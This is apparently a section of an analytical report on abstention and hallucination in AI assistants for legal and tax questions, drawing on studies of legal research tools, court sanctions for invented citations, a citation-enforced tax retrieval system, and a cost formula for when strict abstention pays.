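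Incomplete answers are the closest measure of abstention here. The table shows their share and the risk of hallucination among the remaining answers, both calculated from the published rates of accurate and hallucinated answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Risk among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% | about 18% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 33% | about 26% | about 45% |
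| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 17% | about 64% | about 47% |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on the same share of questions as Lexis+ AI, but it gave far fewer complete answers, and nearly half of those were hallucinations. It searched only a library of practice guides, while Lexis+ AI could also search cases and statutes. Many of its incomplete answers may therefore be due to gaps in the library, which would not reduce the errors in its other answers.

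GPT-4, without access to any documents, hallucinated on 43% of the questions, but the researchers had told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. The result is therefore weak evidence of how it would have performed if allowed to abstain.

LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", which Magesh and colleagues say is true only in the narrow sense that the links led to real documents. In one example, a tool cited a real case that no court had overturned, but the answer relied on that case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, an abortion ruling that the Supreme Court has overturned. A mechanical check would pass this answer, and a support check might too, because the cited case does describe *Casey* that way. To catch the error, the gate has to check every case the answer relies on against a citator, a database that records how later courts have treated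 each case.

Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a single false statement was enough for an answer to count as a hallucination. A gate that checked each claim separately could have kept the accurate parts of some of these answers.

Magesh and colleagues ran the tests between March and May 2024, and the products have changed since. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, later tested different tools. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that three legal tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy in July 2025, and ChatGPT with web search scored 80%. Accuracy scores don't separate wrong answers from abstentions, so they don't show how well the tools decided when to decline.

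Lawyers scored 69% on the same test. If they also got 31% of a tool's withheld questions wrong, the gate would need a rejection precision above 31% to be worthwhile, even if the lawyers worked for free. This comparison probably underestimates lawyers, who can take longer over a hard question or consult a colleague.

A legal tool may also need different thresholds for different places. LLRX cites a study that gave models from 2024 the same legal problems set in three cities. The hallucination rate was 45% for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney, and reached 100% for some local laws.

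### Invented citations in court

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. By February 2026, according to LLRX, there were nearly 1,000 documented cases of lawyers or people representing themselves submitting AI hallucinations to courts. That count leaves out any invented citations that nobody noticed.

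Checking legal citations against a database is one of the clearest uses for a strict gate. A fictitious case can damage a client's claim and a lawyer's reputation, while looking up a citation takes seconds. If the lookup fails, the software can remove only that citation and tell the user to find another. The database has to be reasonably complete, or the gate will reject genuine but obscure cases.

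Checking that a cited case exists doesn't catch harder errors, such as citing a real case that doesn't support the argument. Access to documents may help with these. LLRX describes a randomised trial with 127 law students. Those who used a tool that retrieved legal sources produced about as many hallucinations as those who used no AI. Those who used a reasoning model without retrieval wrote better analysis but introduced more hallucinations.

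People who represent themselves may not have access to a legal database or know how to read a case, so an abstention can leave them with no answer. Magesh and colleagues consider a tool's tendency to accept mistaken beliefs about the law a particular risk for these people, who are less likely than lawyers to notice it.

### Tax guidance

Tax errors are often discovered late, and some are never discovered. In the United States, a taxpayer who claims too large a deduction may learn of the mistake in an audit years later, while one who misses a deduction may never learn of it.

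Suppose an assistant gives a wrong answer about a $10,000 deduction to somebody whose marginal tax rate is 24%. If they wrongly claim it, they underpay by $2,400. They owed that money anyway, so the error costs them interest and perhaps a penalty, usually 20% of the underpayment, or $480. If they wrongly fail to claim it, they lose the full $2,400. If an accountant would charge $200 to answer correctly, a gate pays for itself if its rejection precision is above 42% for the first kind of error (200 ÷ 480, leaving out interest) and above 8% for the second (200 ÷ 2,400). Missed deductions, which nobody is likely to catch, therefore justify a much stricter gate.

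*Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (Shanivendra, 2026) describes an assistant for tax analysts built from 298 public documents issued by the US Internal Revenue Service and the tax authorities of California and New York. The system searches for the passages closest in meaning to the question and abstains if the best match scores below a threshold. Otherwise, a small language model writes an answer in which every paragraph must cite a document and page. If a citation is missing or badly formatted, the software makes the model try again, and the system abstains after repeated failures.

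Human evaluation of answers to 55 questions gave these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Cited text fully supports the claim | 94.5% |
| Claims without evidence | 1.8% |
| Correct abstention | 88.0% |
| Usefulness | 4.2 out of 5 |

These results are promising, but Shanivendra reports neither the coverage nor the number of abstentions. The comparison with ordinary retrieval systems is also only descriptive, so it does not measure how much the citation rule or the abstentions reduced errors.

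The percentages are hard to interpret. The first two match 52 and 1 out of 55, which would mean that the totals include questions the system declined, although an abstention contains no claim that needs support. Shanivendra also describes correct abstention in two ways, as the share of abstentions that were appropriate and as how often the system abstained when the documents had no answer. Under the second definition, the system answered about one in eight of the questions it should have declined.

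A similarity threshold could easily cause that kind of error. A question about residency rules in Oregon would closely match a passage about residency in California, even though the passage doesn't answer it. A gate for tax questions should also check that the cited document covers the same state and tax year as the question.

Shanivendra left out questions that required calculations or a taxpayer's private records. Many people's real tax questions involve one or both, so these results are weak evidence of how an assistant for the public would perform.

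### What professional rules require

The main professional rules make people responsible for checking and don't specify when software must abstain. The German screening guideline requires two radiologists, so a "normal" tag can't replace either of them, however high the AI's confidence score. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires anyone who signs a filing to make a reasonable inquiry into whether the law supports it. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies lawyers' existing duties to AI and says the verification required depends on the tool and the task. The US Treasury's Circular 230 requires tax practitioners to use due diligence when they prepare returns and advise clients.

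These duties help only if people carry them out. The court cases are evidence that some lawyers don't, and members of the public who use a chatbot have no professional duty to check its answers. A developer can't assume that users will follow a warning to verify them.

### When strict abstention pays

The cost rule for fallbacks can take account of how likely people are to notice an error. Let d be the chance that somebody catches an error before it does harm, so that an error costs (1 − d) × k on average. As before, f is the expense of using the fallback, including any delay, and e is the share of withheld questions that the fallback gets wrong. If people catch the fallback's errors equally often, a gate is worth having when its rejection precision p satisfies

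p > e + f ÷ ((1 − d) × k)

Suppose an uncaught legal error costs $10,000, a lawyer charges $100 to answer a withheld question, and the lawyer is wrong 10% of the time. If nobody checks the answers, withholding saves money only when more than 11% of the withheld answers would have been wrong. If a careful assistant catches 95% of errors, an error costs only $500 on average, and the threshold rises to 30%. Reliable checking weakens the case for strict abstention, although checking has its own cost.

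The rule suggests different designs for different situations, even within one field:

| Situation | Who might catch an error | If the system abstains | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain screening mammogram | Possibly nobody until symptoms appear | Two radiologists read it | Abstain |
| Doubtful sentence in a clinical summary | A doctor who checks the record | The doctor checks that sentence | Highlight it |
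| Suspected poisoning at home | Possibly nobody in time | The family loses time | Give emergency instructions at once |
| Case citation in a lawyer's filing | The opponent or judge, after filing | The lawyer looks for another case | Block any citation that fails the lookup |
| Tax question months before the deadline | An auditor years later, or nobody | The user asks an accountant | Abstain |
| The same tax question on the last evening | An auditor years later, or nobody | The user guesses or files late | Show the relevant passage and state what is uncertain |

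The two tax questions differ only in how long the user can wait. With months to go, the user can pay an accountant and wait a little for the answer. On the last evening, the user may have no accountant to ask, so f is much higher and a stricter threshold may do more harm than good. An assistant could ask when the user needs the answer and adjust its threshold accordingly. It should still not invent a rule, but it could show the closest official guidance and explain how to request more time to file.
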